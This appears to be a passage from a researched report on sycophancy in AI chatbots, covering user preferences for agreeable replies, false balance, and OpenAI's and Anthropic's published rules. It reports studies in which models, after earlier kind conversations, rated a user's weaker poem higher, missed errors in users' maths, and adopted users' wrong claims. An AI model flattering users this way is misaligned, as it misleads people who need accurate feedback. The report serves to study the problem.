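Users may like a chatbot less when it agrees with them less. Naveed and Fain's objective persona got lower ratings than the default, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred agreeable replies. Leung and Urminsky's broader answers didn't have this problem, perhaps because people mind being told what they left out less than being contradicted.

People can also come to ignore constant opposition. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups that made decisions with an AI devil's advocate. One participant ignored the AI more as the discussion went on, but a junior member said the AI made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion.

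Balance can mislead when a question has a settled answer. Leung and Urminsky use the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. Broader results would dilute the misinformation for someone who searched for the false story, but they might introduce it to someone who hadn't. An instruction to cover both sides therefore suits a question about the effects of caffeine better than one about a false rumour.

For some requests, the AI should follow the user's preference. A songwriter who wants a sad ending, for example, doesn't need arguments for a happy one. Dubois and colleagues caution that aggressive measures against sycophancy could make replies less comforting when someone needs support, and suggest exempting such conversations.

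Kindness is appropriate when a user asks for it after a painful event, but it can carry over into conversations where the user needs accurate feedback, such as when a student asks whether a solution is right. Liang and colleagues also had users ask for kindness after an event such as the loss of a pet, and mention a hobby in which criticism hurt. With notes from those conversations, Sonnet 5 preferred the user's weaker poem over a better one 84% of the time, compared with 52.5% without them. Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of the user's incorrect maths solutions with the notes, compared with 22% without them.

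### Developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against sycophancy. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that "Don't be sycophantic" and "Assume an objective point of view" are both user-level rules. They are therefore defaults, which a user can override by explicitly asking for a one-sided answer. The rules also address false balance. Models should take clear positions on matters such as disinformation, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports.

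Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Amanda Askell, its main author, said in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, though it shouldn't be harsh. Anthropic also distinguishes sincere statements from "performative" ones, which, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, include playing devil's advocate. So when the shop owner asks Claude to argue against her plan, Anthropic's honesty rules don't require the reply to be Claude's actual assessment.

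The companies' models don't always follow these rules. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor in Anthropic's own tests, but it adopted at least 56% of users' wrong claims in Shapira and colleagues' test.
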